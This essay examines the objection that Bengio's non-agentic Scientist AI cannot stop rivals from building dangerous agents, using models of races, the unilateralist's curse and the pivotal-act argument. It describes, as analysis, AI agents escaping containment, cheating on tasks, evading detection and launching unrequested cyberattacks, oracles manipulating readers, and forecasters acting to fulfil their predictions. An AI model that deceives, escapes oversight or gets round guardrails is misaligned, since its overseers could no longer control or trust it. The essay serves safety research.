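# The objection that one safe non-agentic AI does not stop others from building agents

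## What Scientist AI is and what the objection says

Scientist AI is a design for a powerful artificial intelligence that predicts and explains but pursues no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a safer alternative to the autonomous systems that the leading AI companies are racing to build. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in his field. He now develops the design at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million in philanthropic funding, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

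Bengio worries about agents, which are AI systems that choose actions in the world to reach goals, over many steps and with little supervision. He and his co-authors argue that agents more capable than people might protect themselves, deceive their operators and escape human control, which in the worst case could cause human extinction. Scientist AI would offer much of the usefulness of advanced AI without that risk. An obvious objection is that it would do so only for those who choose to use it. Other companies, governments and individuals could still build dangerous agents, and a resulting catastrophe would affect everyone, including the people who built the safe system.

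### What makes an AI an agent

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions available to a system, which determine how much it can change. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but unable to move, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal.

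Goal-directedness is the hardest to define. A chess program has it, because it favours winning over losing. A program that sorts medical scans into healthy and diseased does not have it if training merely fits its probabilities to the data. If training gives one of the two classes double weight, though, the program acquires a preference. According to the paper, a language model that has only learned the patterns of human text has no goals, but companies then train it on people's ratings of its answers, which usually gives it some. Even without that further training, the model will imitate a person with a goal if the prompt describes one.

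The authors claim that an AI needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one of them would deal with most of the risk of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence. Its designers try to remove goal-directedness entirely, and they limit its affordances to giving probabilities. Their argument requires removing only one property, but they work on two because agency comes in degrees and either safeguard might partly fail.

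### The predictor and its training

The central part of the design is the predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" as a sample input and 0.05 as the output. The models behind chatbots instead compute how likely one string of words is to follow another, so they can assign a high probability to a falsehood that people often repeat.

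LawZero plans to train the predictor on much the same text that chatbots learn from, sorted into factual statements and communication acts. Direct measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of computer programs count as factual statements. Everything else is recorded as a communication act, meaning that some person said something at some time and place. Bengio gave the example of the flat Earth in a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. The training data would record that somebody said the Earth is flat, and the predictor would have to explain that fact. The Earth might really be flat, or the speaker might belong to a group with a false belief. The second explanation fits the rest of the data far better. Hypotheses about the world have the same format as factual statements, so a user can put a question in that format and get an estimate of what is true, whereas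 an ordinary language model would imitate what somebody might say.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put this in the language of Bayesian statistics, the theory of how evidence should change beliefs. Write D for the sorted data, P₀ for the probabilities before any data come in, y for a statement and x for its context. The predictor Q should then approximate the probability of y given both the context and the data:

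Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

The starting probabilities favour simple theories. In the 2025 version of the design, each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability. Where several theories fit the data, the predictor averages over them. If two equally good theories put the chance that an action does harm at 80% and at zero, the predictor's output should be 40%, whereas a model trained in the ordinary way might settle on either theory and output its figure with confidence.

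Training also never rewards the predictor for what its predictions bring about. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and has to forecast the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing to lose. An AI trained with rewards for accurate forecasts of the future could likewise act to make its forecasts come true, and Bengio points out that a world without people would be much easier to predict. LawZero therefore scores the predictor only on its fit to a fixed body of past data. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks about them, but those effects never feed back into its training. LawZero calls this property consequence-invariance.

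The 2026 paper proves that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. If all possible predictors are grouped by how closely they approach the ideal answers, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny, because serious harm would take many false answers that all fit together, and that C is small, because nothing in the training pushes the predictor towards harm. The proof establishes the bound but does not show that C and R are small. That claim rests on argument and on assumptions that LawZero proposes to test by experiment.

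LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, lists what the safety case does not cover: deliberate misuse by people, one-off honest mistakes, and larger agentic systems that contain the predictor. Much of the design had also not been built in 2026. Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero would begin by running demonstrations on small models, under about ten billion parameters, and by adapting existing models. A full-sized system would need money from companies, governments or philanthropists.

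### The toxin query

Nothing in this training stops the predictor from assigning a probability to a poison recipe as readily as to a weather forecast. LawZero handles this outside the predictor, with a scaffold and a guardrail. The scaffold is ordinary code that selects the questions sent to the predictor and processes its answers. The guardrail estimates the probability that an output or action causes harm and blocks it if that probability is above a set threshold. It needs no separate model, since the scaffold can use the same predictor to make this estimate.

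In LawZero's toy example, a user submits the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The scaffold passes the statement to the predictor, which returns a probability of 55%. The scaffold withholds this figure while it queries the predictor for the probability that releasing it would lead to one of the harms on the designers' list. The predictor returns 30%. It also estimates the probability of the same harms if the system releases nothing. For a deadly toxin, 30% is far too high, so the user receives only a "noprediction" symbol.

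The estimated risk of harm if the AI stays silent can affect whether the guardrail blocks an answer. In the 2026 paper, the guardrail compares the risks with and without the answer as log-odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. LawZero's example includes no figure for silence, so suppose it is 1%. The odds of harm are then about 0.43 with the answer and 0.01 without it, a ratio of 42, whose logarithm is about 3.7. Suppose instead that the user could easily get the same information elsewhere and the risk under silence is already 29%. The ratio drops to 1.05 and its logarithm to 0.05, and a guardrail might well let the answer through. The comparison isolates the harm that this one system adds, which fits its designers' use of "safety" to mean safety from Scientist AI itself. Harm that would happen anyway, from a rival's chatbot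 or an agent in someone else's data centre, appears on both sides and largely drops out.

### What it is for

Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for the system. One is as a research tool that would assign probabilities to rival theories about, say, a disease, and propose the experiments that should best narrow down those theories. People would run the experiments, add the results to the data, and repeat the cycle. Bengio and colleagues see no need for an agent at any step.

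The system could also serve as a guardrail on agents by applying the check from the toxin query to an action that another AI proposes. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper by other researchers who treat Scientist AI as one layer in a larger set of controls, gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and ordinary code compares them with fixed thresholds before the agent installs the patch. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent will find ways round it.

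Finally, Scientist AI could help researchers design safer AI, including systems more intelligent than people. Researchers would ask it whether a superintelligent agent can be safe and, if so, how to build one. They could ask an agent the same questions, but an agent with its own goals might hide a back door in the code it gives them, and they might not find it.

### The objection in steps

Scientist AI has drawn other criticisms, which need separating from this one. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the case that the predictor would itself be unsafe and that the method for building it would fall short. Wiblin, introducing his interview, reports a worry about timing: frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Someone who presses the present objection can set all that aside. Let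 the predictor work as its designers hope, and let it arrive in time. The argument then runs:

1. The danger comes from whichever dangerous agent anyone builds.
2. A safe predictor does not remove other people's ability to build such an agent.
3. A safe predictor does not remove their motive for building one.
4. Therefore a safe predictor does not reduce the danger.

Bengio would accept the objection's opening premise, and recent events support it. His September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, reviews several months in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and launched cyberattacks that nobody had specified as a goal. A predictor running on a separate server would not have affected these incidents unless somebody had connected it to the agents involved.

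The premise about ability is close to a truism. LawZero's success would take no chips, code or engineers away from anybody.

The 2025 paper gives a full account of the motives for building agents. It cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth on the order of 10 quadrillion dollars, and it describes military competition between states and people's tendency to believe that their own work does good. It also mentions people who would be glad to see AI replace humanity. In the interview, Bengio called the companies' risk-taking "locally rational" because a company that held back a dangerous model for safety would drop out of the race and become irrelevant. Wiblin similarly said that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI, until recently, was that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one.

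The premises are strong, but they show only that a safe predictor does not end the danger, which is a much weaker claim than the stated conclusion. A smoke detector, for example, saves lives even though it removes neither the ability nor the motive of an arsonist. The objection has a weak version, that a safe predictor is not enough, and a strong version, that it makes no difference.

A numerical example shows how different the weak and strong versions are. Let b be the probability that somebody builds a dangerous agent, and d the probability that such an agent causes a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is b × d. The weak version is true if b × d remains unacceptably high after the predictor arrives, while the strong version is true only if the predictor leaves b × d unchanged. Suppose, using invented figures, that the predictor lowers b from 50% to 40% and d from 20% to 15%. The risk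 then falls from 10% to 6%. Nobody should be content with 6% (Bengio says that even a 1% chance of something really bad is unacceptable to him), so the weak version is true. The strong version is false, and the reduction of four percentage points would be an excellent reason to build the predictor.

### What Bengio concedes

Bengio accepts the weak version of the objection, and did so before LawZero existed. *Business Insider's An AI 'godfather' is raising a red flag over AI agents (2025)* appeared on 24 January, during the World Economic Forum in Davos. Bengio said there that companies were pouring resources into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", and he called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible", as Fortune (2026) later recounted. This suggests he did not expect a safer design to remove that pressure. That April, in the recorded talk *AI Catastrophic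 Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed using non-agentic AI to monitor agents and also asked for regulation.

The 2025 paper also acknowledges that people may develop agents despite the risks, and gives this as the reason for designing Scientist AI to work as a guardrail too. It says that technical solutions alone cannot deal with people who misuse the system or turn it into an agent, and that laws and treaties are also needed. It adds that regulations and treaties can reduce the risk of a rogue superintelligence but cannot remove it, and that humanity might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a non-agentic predictor is enough.

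By 2026 Bengio was raising the objection himself. "What the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals", he told 80,000 Hours, and he asked how a predictor without goals helps with that. Part of his answer was the guardrail. Another part was LawZero's new plan to build an agent on top of the predictor. He hopes this agent will carry the same kind of safety guarantee. He added that neither would stop a person who wants AI to replace humanity and simply removes the guardrail, and concluded that "technical safety is not sufficient".

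### Four ways a predictor might still help

Bengio denies the strong version of the objection. Answering it requires showing how the existence of a safe predictor would lower b, the chance that somebody builds a dangerous agent, or d, the chance that the agent then causes a catastrophe. It might do so in four ways.

The most direct option is for whoever holds the predictor to use its knowledge to stop anyone else from finishing a dangerous agent, regardless of what they wanted or what the law allowed. If this worked, it would sharply reduce b. But it fits poorly with Bengio's politics, since he argues in the interview that no single party should be able to decide what happens with AI.

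A developer could instead defend against rivals' agents without trying to stop rivals from building them. The predictor might speed up research into cybersecurity or medicine, or screen the actions of agents whose operators agree to install it. This approach leaves b unchanged and lowers d. How far d falls depends on whether defenders can protect people from an agent whose owner does not intend to restrain it.

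Bengio puts more weight on changing what rivals choose to build. He says companies take risks because they do not know how to be both competitive and safe, and that most of them would take a system that offered both. Wiblin replied, "Depending on the cost." Bengio agreed and said he did not expect the cost to be very different, though somebody still has to build the system to find out. This approach would not stop the few who would choose the dangerous option regardless of cost.

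Scientist AI might support legal limits on developers who would otherwise build agents. Bengio and colleagues hope that states will find it easier to agree on rules against the most dangerous systems if they can get many of the benefits of AI in a safer way. Bengio told Wiblin that governments currently hold back because they fear that safety rules would give other countries an advantage, and that a demonstrably safe and competent AI would make it "much easier to regulate". He added that governments would still have to regulate, because some companies will do the bad thing even when a good alternative is available.

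## How the number of possible builders changes the problem

The chance b that somebody builds a dangerous agent depends on how many actors could build one and how likely each is to do it. A few promises and a single law might lower b considerably if only three companies had the ability, but if fifty organisations in a dozen countries had it, a promise from one of them would lower b very little. The strength of the objection to Scientist AI therefore depends on how many possible builders there actually are, and the objection is much stronger if there are many.

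### A model with independent builders

Suppose that n actors could each build a dangerous agent, and that each does so with probability p, whatever the others do. They all hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore

b = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When one actor gives up the idea for good, b falls by p(1 − p)^(n−1). This is the probability that the actor would have built the agent and that nobody else would have. In every other case its restraint leaves the outcome as it was, either because it would have held back anyway or because somebody else builds the agent. With p at 5%, the figures are:

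| Number of actors | Chance that someone builds | Fall if one actor abstains | Fall if p halves for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 4.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 10 | 40% | 3.2 points | 17.8 points |
| 50 | 92% | 0.4 points | 20.5 points |

With three actors, halving p for everyone lowers b about one and a half times as much as a single actor abstaining. With fifty actors, it lowers b about fifty times as much, from 92% to 72%. Unilateral restraint, meaning one developer's decision not to build something dangerous while others remain free to build it, therefore loses nearly all its value when there are many actors, while a change that affects every actor keeps its value.

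The objection is therefore right about a developer that builds a predictor instead of an agent and does nothing else. When many actors could build agents, Scientist AI would have to lower p for many of them at once, or reduce the number who are able to build, to change b much.

Even a change that lowers every actor's chance of building an agent (p) may have a limited effect. Halving p from 5% to 2.5% has about the same effect as removing half the actors, so with 200 actors the chance that at least one builds an agent (b) would still be above 99%. To bring b down to 10% with 50 actors, p would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

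### Where independence fails

Real actors differ in how reckless they are, and those who abstain for safety would probably have been careful anyway. If nine actors have a p of 5% and a tenth has a p of 50%, b is 68%. It falls by 1.7 points if one of the careful nine abstains, but by 31.5 points if the reckless one does.

Actors can also share a mistake. If ten companies train their models by the same recipe, and that recipe might have a hidden flaw, either all ten build a dangerous agent or none does. In that extreme case, b is 5% however many companies there are, and one company's abstention would not reduce the risk. Correcting the recipe would remove the risk entirely.

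Finally, actors respond to each other. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do so. Each company's p therefore depends on what its rivals do, and the value of abstaining could be larger or smaller than the table shows. With ten actors at 5% each, b is 40%. If one abstains and its example lowers p for the other nine to 4%, b falls to 31%. If the nine instead see a market opportunity and their p rises to 6%, b rises to 43%, which is higher than if no one had abstained.

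### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe how p can be high even among people who all want what is best for everyone, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

In their model, each actor must decide whether to take a step that would affect everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The step has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if that estimate is above zero. If V is negative, everyone ought to hold back, but an actor with a large enough positive error will go ahead in good faith. With more actors, the highest estimate tends to be further above V, and one estimate above zero is enough for the step to be taken. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

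The effect is large even in small groups. Let V be −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced them but had not. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

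AI developers are in a similar position when they decide whether an agent is safe enough to release. They have incomplete evidence, they disagree about it, and the most optimistic of them decides for the rest. A trustworthy predictor could help by improving their estimates. If every developer in the four-actor example consulted a system that halved its typical error, each would go wrong only 2% of the time, and the chance that at least one goes ahead would fall from about 50% to 9%. (This assumes that their remaining errors are independent. If all four adopted the predictor's answer, a mistake in that answer would mislead all of them.) But better evidence only prevents mistakes, so it would not stop people who want AI to replace humanity.

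Bostrom and colleagues start with the same remedy, pooling data and reasoning, but warn that disagreement often survives full disclosure. If the actors still disagree, each can require a higher estimate before acting. Under the paper's assumptions, that estimate should exceed 0.54 when there are two actors and 1 when there are four. The group can also vote or defer to an existing law. With AI, however, national laws put governments in the position of the original actors, and the most optimistic government is the most likely to permit the step. Such laws reduce the number of actors, since all the companies under one government count as one, but the curse continues between countries.

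A plan that needs everyone's consent has the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic member can block it. If each of fifty countries has an independent 5% chance of refusing to sign a treaty, and the treaty needs all of them, it fails 92% of the time, by the same arithmetic as before. Anyone who wants international limits on agents therefore has good reason to prefer a treaty that can take effect once a few large powers have joined.

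Some people doubt that the unilateralist's curse is harmful overall. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favour their advice. Many advances came from mavericks whom most contemporaries opposed, and Daniel Ellsberg would presumably have lost a vote among his colleagues on whether to leak the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. This reply seems adequate for dangerous agents, because a society can benefit from tolerating many harmful mavericks for the sake of a few brilliant ones only if it survives them all.

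### A race to be first

The actors in the unilateralist's curse are not selfish. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models what happens when developers want to win.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing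 only its own choice.

The mathematics is simplest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. Against this, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when

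s = μ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety. In this model a newcomer adds a possible source of disaster and also makes everybody else more careless, which the model of independent builders leaves out.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which all the teams know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

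| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest here because a team that can't tell whether it is in a close race has less reason to act as if it were. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 1, the safety level is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

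Adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. The winner among many teams is probably very capable, so it does not need to cut corners to win.

Today's developers publish benchmark scores within days of a release and know roughly where they stand, so their situation is closer to the case of public information than to the case of ignorance. In another chapter of the 2025 collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that openness makes a race between states safer, because the danger comes from governments misjudging what their rivals have. Both arguments could be right, because Kreps is concerned with wars that start from a misunderstanding, while Armstrong and colleagues are concerned with developers who know that a rival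 is right behind them.

In the race model, unilateral restraint also helps somewhat more, at least when there are few teams. In the no-information case with μ = 2 and e = 1, if one of five teams withdraws, the risk falls from 60% to 50% because the remaining four become more careful. If one of ten withdraws, the risk falls only from 80% to 78%.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend research into approaches in which risk-taking brings little reward. LawZero hopes to do something close to this. In the model, such approaches raise μ, and doubling μ from 2 to 4 lowers the risk with five ignorant teams from 60% to 20%. Whether Scientist AI would have that effect depends on how much performance a developer gives up by choosing it.

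The model fits the leading companies better than it fits other builders. It counts only the first AI, so in the model a reckless team that finishes a year later does no harm. The objection to Scientist AI is largely about such latecomers.

### How many developers are near the frontier

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capability score. In its data from May 2026, OpenAI led with a score of about 159, and Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model within five points of that. Three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, were within ten points, which is about five months of progress at that year's pace. Others, including xAI and DeepSeek, also train large models. A fair estimate of the number of possible builders at that date is therefore between four and about ten, depending on how close to the leader a developer has to be before its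 agents are dangerous.

The Chinese companies may be falling further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that their models could end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

With seven developers and p at 5%, b is 30%, and it falls by 3.7 percentage points if one of them abstains. That reduction is far from negligible, so the number of rivals alone is not enough to conclude that restraint by a leading company is pointless.

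The cost of computing power keeps the group of possible builders small. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, puts 2026 spending on computing clusters by America's largest technology companies at about $670 billion. It also reports that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China.

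Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed it. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

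Smuggling would not easily close the gap. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if the company smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Builders who need this much hardware are hard to hide, so many plans for enforcing limits on AI begin with monitoring chips.

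### How quickly the rest catch up

This concentration determines who leads. It gives much weaker protection against somebody reaching the level that the leaders reached last year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, although it labels that figure speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 with about the same capability score, and took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, or less than one-eightieth as many. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training runs often achieve about 40% of that. At that rate, a site the size of Horinger could train a Kimi K2.5 in about two days. (The comparison flatters Moonshot if it learned from the outputs of stronger models, since somebody else paid to train those.)

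Hardware is also becoming more plentiful. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a project that needs 10% of the world's capacity today would need 3% next year and less than 1% the year after, even if nobody found a more efficient method.

Most people who want a capable model do not have to train one, because they can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run and modify. Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones vary with the kind of test:

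| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks deserves some weight, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. All of these estimates are under a year. The models also get easier to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the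 frontier's performance within a year.

For example, in October 2026 Epoch AI's researchers reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 per release.

### Who the builders are

Only a few organisations can train a frontier model, but open-weight releases let a great many people modify one from last year. The two groups respond to different pressures, so no single value of n, the number of possible builders, can describe the situation.

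The companies that train frontier models are the easiest builders to find and regulate. They have offices, bank accounts and large data centers, and their governments can fine them or cut off their electricity. They also watch one another closely, so a company that would never hold back alone may welcome a rule that holds all of them back.

There are also few states, but a government can exempt itself from its own laws. Brundage expects some government agencies to have their own frontier systems, mostly obtained from private companies. So even if a company decides not to use its model as a dangerous agent, its government may do so if it has a copy. Other governments can respond with treaties, threats or export controls, but these are less reliable than a court order against a company.

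Almost no agreement could bind the people who modify open-weight models. There may be many thousands of them, most of them harmless, and nobody has a list. They can remove the developer's safeguards. The UK's AISI describes the risk from releasing a dangerous open-weight model as persistent and irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. The law can still bind the company that decides whether to publish the weights. But in August 2026, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk did not extend to open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

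Another example with invented figures shows how much depends on that decision. If seven frontier companies each have a p of 5%, b is 30%. Now suppose one of them publishes the weights of a model that could serve as a dangerous agent, and a thousand people try to modify it, each with only a 0.1% chance of building such an agent. Then b rises to 74%. If one of the seven companies gave up on its own agent but the weights were still published, b would be only 1.4 points lower. If all seven kept such weights private, b would stay at 30%. But the decision to publish is itself subject to the unilateralist's curse, because several companies release open weights and only one of them has to judge a model harmless for its weights to be published.

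Someone can become a builder by stealing a company's model weights. Brundage cites security experts at RAND, the American research institute, who found that frontier companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against the most sophisticated state attackers. He adds that OpenAI was reportedly hacked in 2023. A thief avoids the cost of training and needs only enough chips to adapt and run the model, so even a state with a small share of the world's computing power could quickly become a builder. Companies' promises do not bind a thief, and the law will rarely catch one who works for a foreign government. The best available protection is for companies to secure their weights or not to create the dangerous model at all. Restraint by a leading developer can therefore be worth more than p(1 − p)^(n−1), because nobody can steal a model that was never trained.

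## Whether a system that only answers questions could stop rival projects

If dozens of groups could build a dangerous agent, whoever holds a safe predictor might try to stop them all instead of hoping that each one holds back. Scientist AI only returns probabilities, so people would have to stop the projects themselves, using its predictions as advice. Researchers debated this kind of system for more than a decade before LawZero existed, mostly asking whether an AI that only answers questions would be safe. A few also asked whether it could protect anyone from other people's AI, and the best-known answer is that it could not.

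### Tool AI

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made an early case for building "tool AI", a powerful AI that does not act, instead of an agent. Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute hoped to work out goals so benign that an agent far more intelligent than people could safely pursue them. Karnofsky thought such an agent would be more than 90% likely to cause disaster, even if a hundred leading experts had checked the argument for its safety.

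A tool, in Karnofsky's sense, calculates which action would best achieve some result, given a fixed set of data, and displays the calculation. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so people who could build a powerful agent could probably build a powerful tool. He also distinguished a tool, which has no goals, from an AI that has goals and is kept in a locked box. Scientist AI is a tool by his definition.

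Karnofsky had already heard a version of this objection, that people would build agents anyway to gain power before their competitors did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's theory of benign goals, and that the solution was "security measures" to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He thereby conceded that tool AI would not stop anyone by itself. He did not describe the measures or say whether a tool could help with them.

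Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered him later that year, arguing mainly that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. A chess computer can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason is a search through billions of positions. An AI might report that some DNA sequence produces a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm it. If the designers then select for answers that people find convincing or pleasing, they may get answers that manipulate people. Yudkowsky also doubted that people would settle for tools. Cars apply stability control without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because waiting for human approval would take too long.

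Both men were partly right. The chatbots of the early 2020s could discuss almost any subject while doing little except answer questions, as Karnofsky would have expected. But companies soon let the same kind of model act on computers, because customers wanted the work done without having to approve every step.

### Oracles

Other researchers called a question-answering AI an oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), defined it as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow design was hard to control. They assumed that an oracle has goals, which Karnofsky complained about. An oracle with goals might choose its answers for their effect on its readers. Yudkowsky had the same worry in his earlier essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, where he called a far more powerful mind with different values frightening even if it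 only "wants to answer questions".

One response is to keep restricting the oracle until it can do no harm. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue on the AI alignment website Arbital, takes this approach to its limit. Alice proposes an oracle in a sealed chamber on the Moon, connected to Earth only by radio. Bob objects that it could manipulate whoever reads the answers, so she limits the answers to a few bits. Bob replies that even a choice between two policies could steer the world towards a hostile AI. Alice ends up with a machine that may only prove theorems chosen in advance. A separate program checks each proof, reports 1 or 0, and is then destroyed. Bob agrees that this might be safe but says the machine is now useless.

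Alice suggests asking the machine about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She answers that it could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob replies that research on AI alignment would hardly benefit, because most of the work is thinking up the right theorems, not proving them.

Alice has to give up so much because neither she nor Bob can trust the oracle's answers. Bengio proposes making the answers trustworthy, so that people can ask about policies, rivals and weapons without worrying that the system has an agenda. If that works, Bob's complaint that the oracle is useless becomes much weaker, but the answers might still not be enough to stop rival projects.

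### The argument for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky gave his reasons for thinking they would not be enough in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of the ways in which he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Put in order, the relevant steps are:

1. The ability to build an AI that could destroy the world will spread. Two years after the leader has it, five other groups will have it too.
2. If these groups remain free to build, one of them will eventually build an AI that kills everyone.
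3. A safe AI that leaves them free therefore saves nobody. Someone must use advanced AI to stop them, which is a pivotal act.
4. People cannot do this now, because their opponents are about as capable as they are. An AI that made it possible would have to know things that people do not.
5. People could not check a plan that relied on such knowledge before carrying it out.
6. An AI able to produce the plan could also kill everyone if something went wrong with it.
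7. Therefore no AI is both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough for a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky's usual example of an act that would stop rival projects is disabling all the world's AI chips. He offers it as a rough measure of the power required and says he does not advocate it.

The claim about spreading looks sound, and if anything too cautious, because in May 2026 six companies were within about five months of the leader in general capability.

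The claim that somebody will eventually build the fatal AI depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose that each of seven developers has an independent 5% chance of building a dangerous agent every year. The chance that at least one does is 30% in the first year and 83% within five years. If a safe predictor halved each developer's annual chance, the five-year figure would fall to 59%, but the twenty-year figure would still be 97%. Yudkowsky similarly argues that voluntary restraint only delays the deadline. He allows one exception, a severe worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software.

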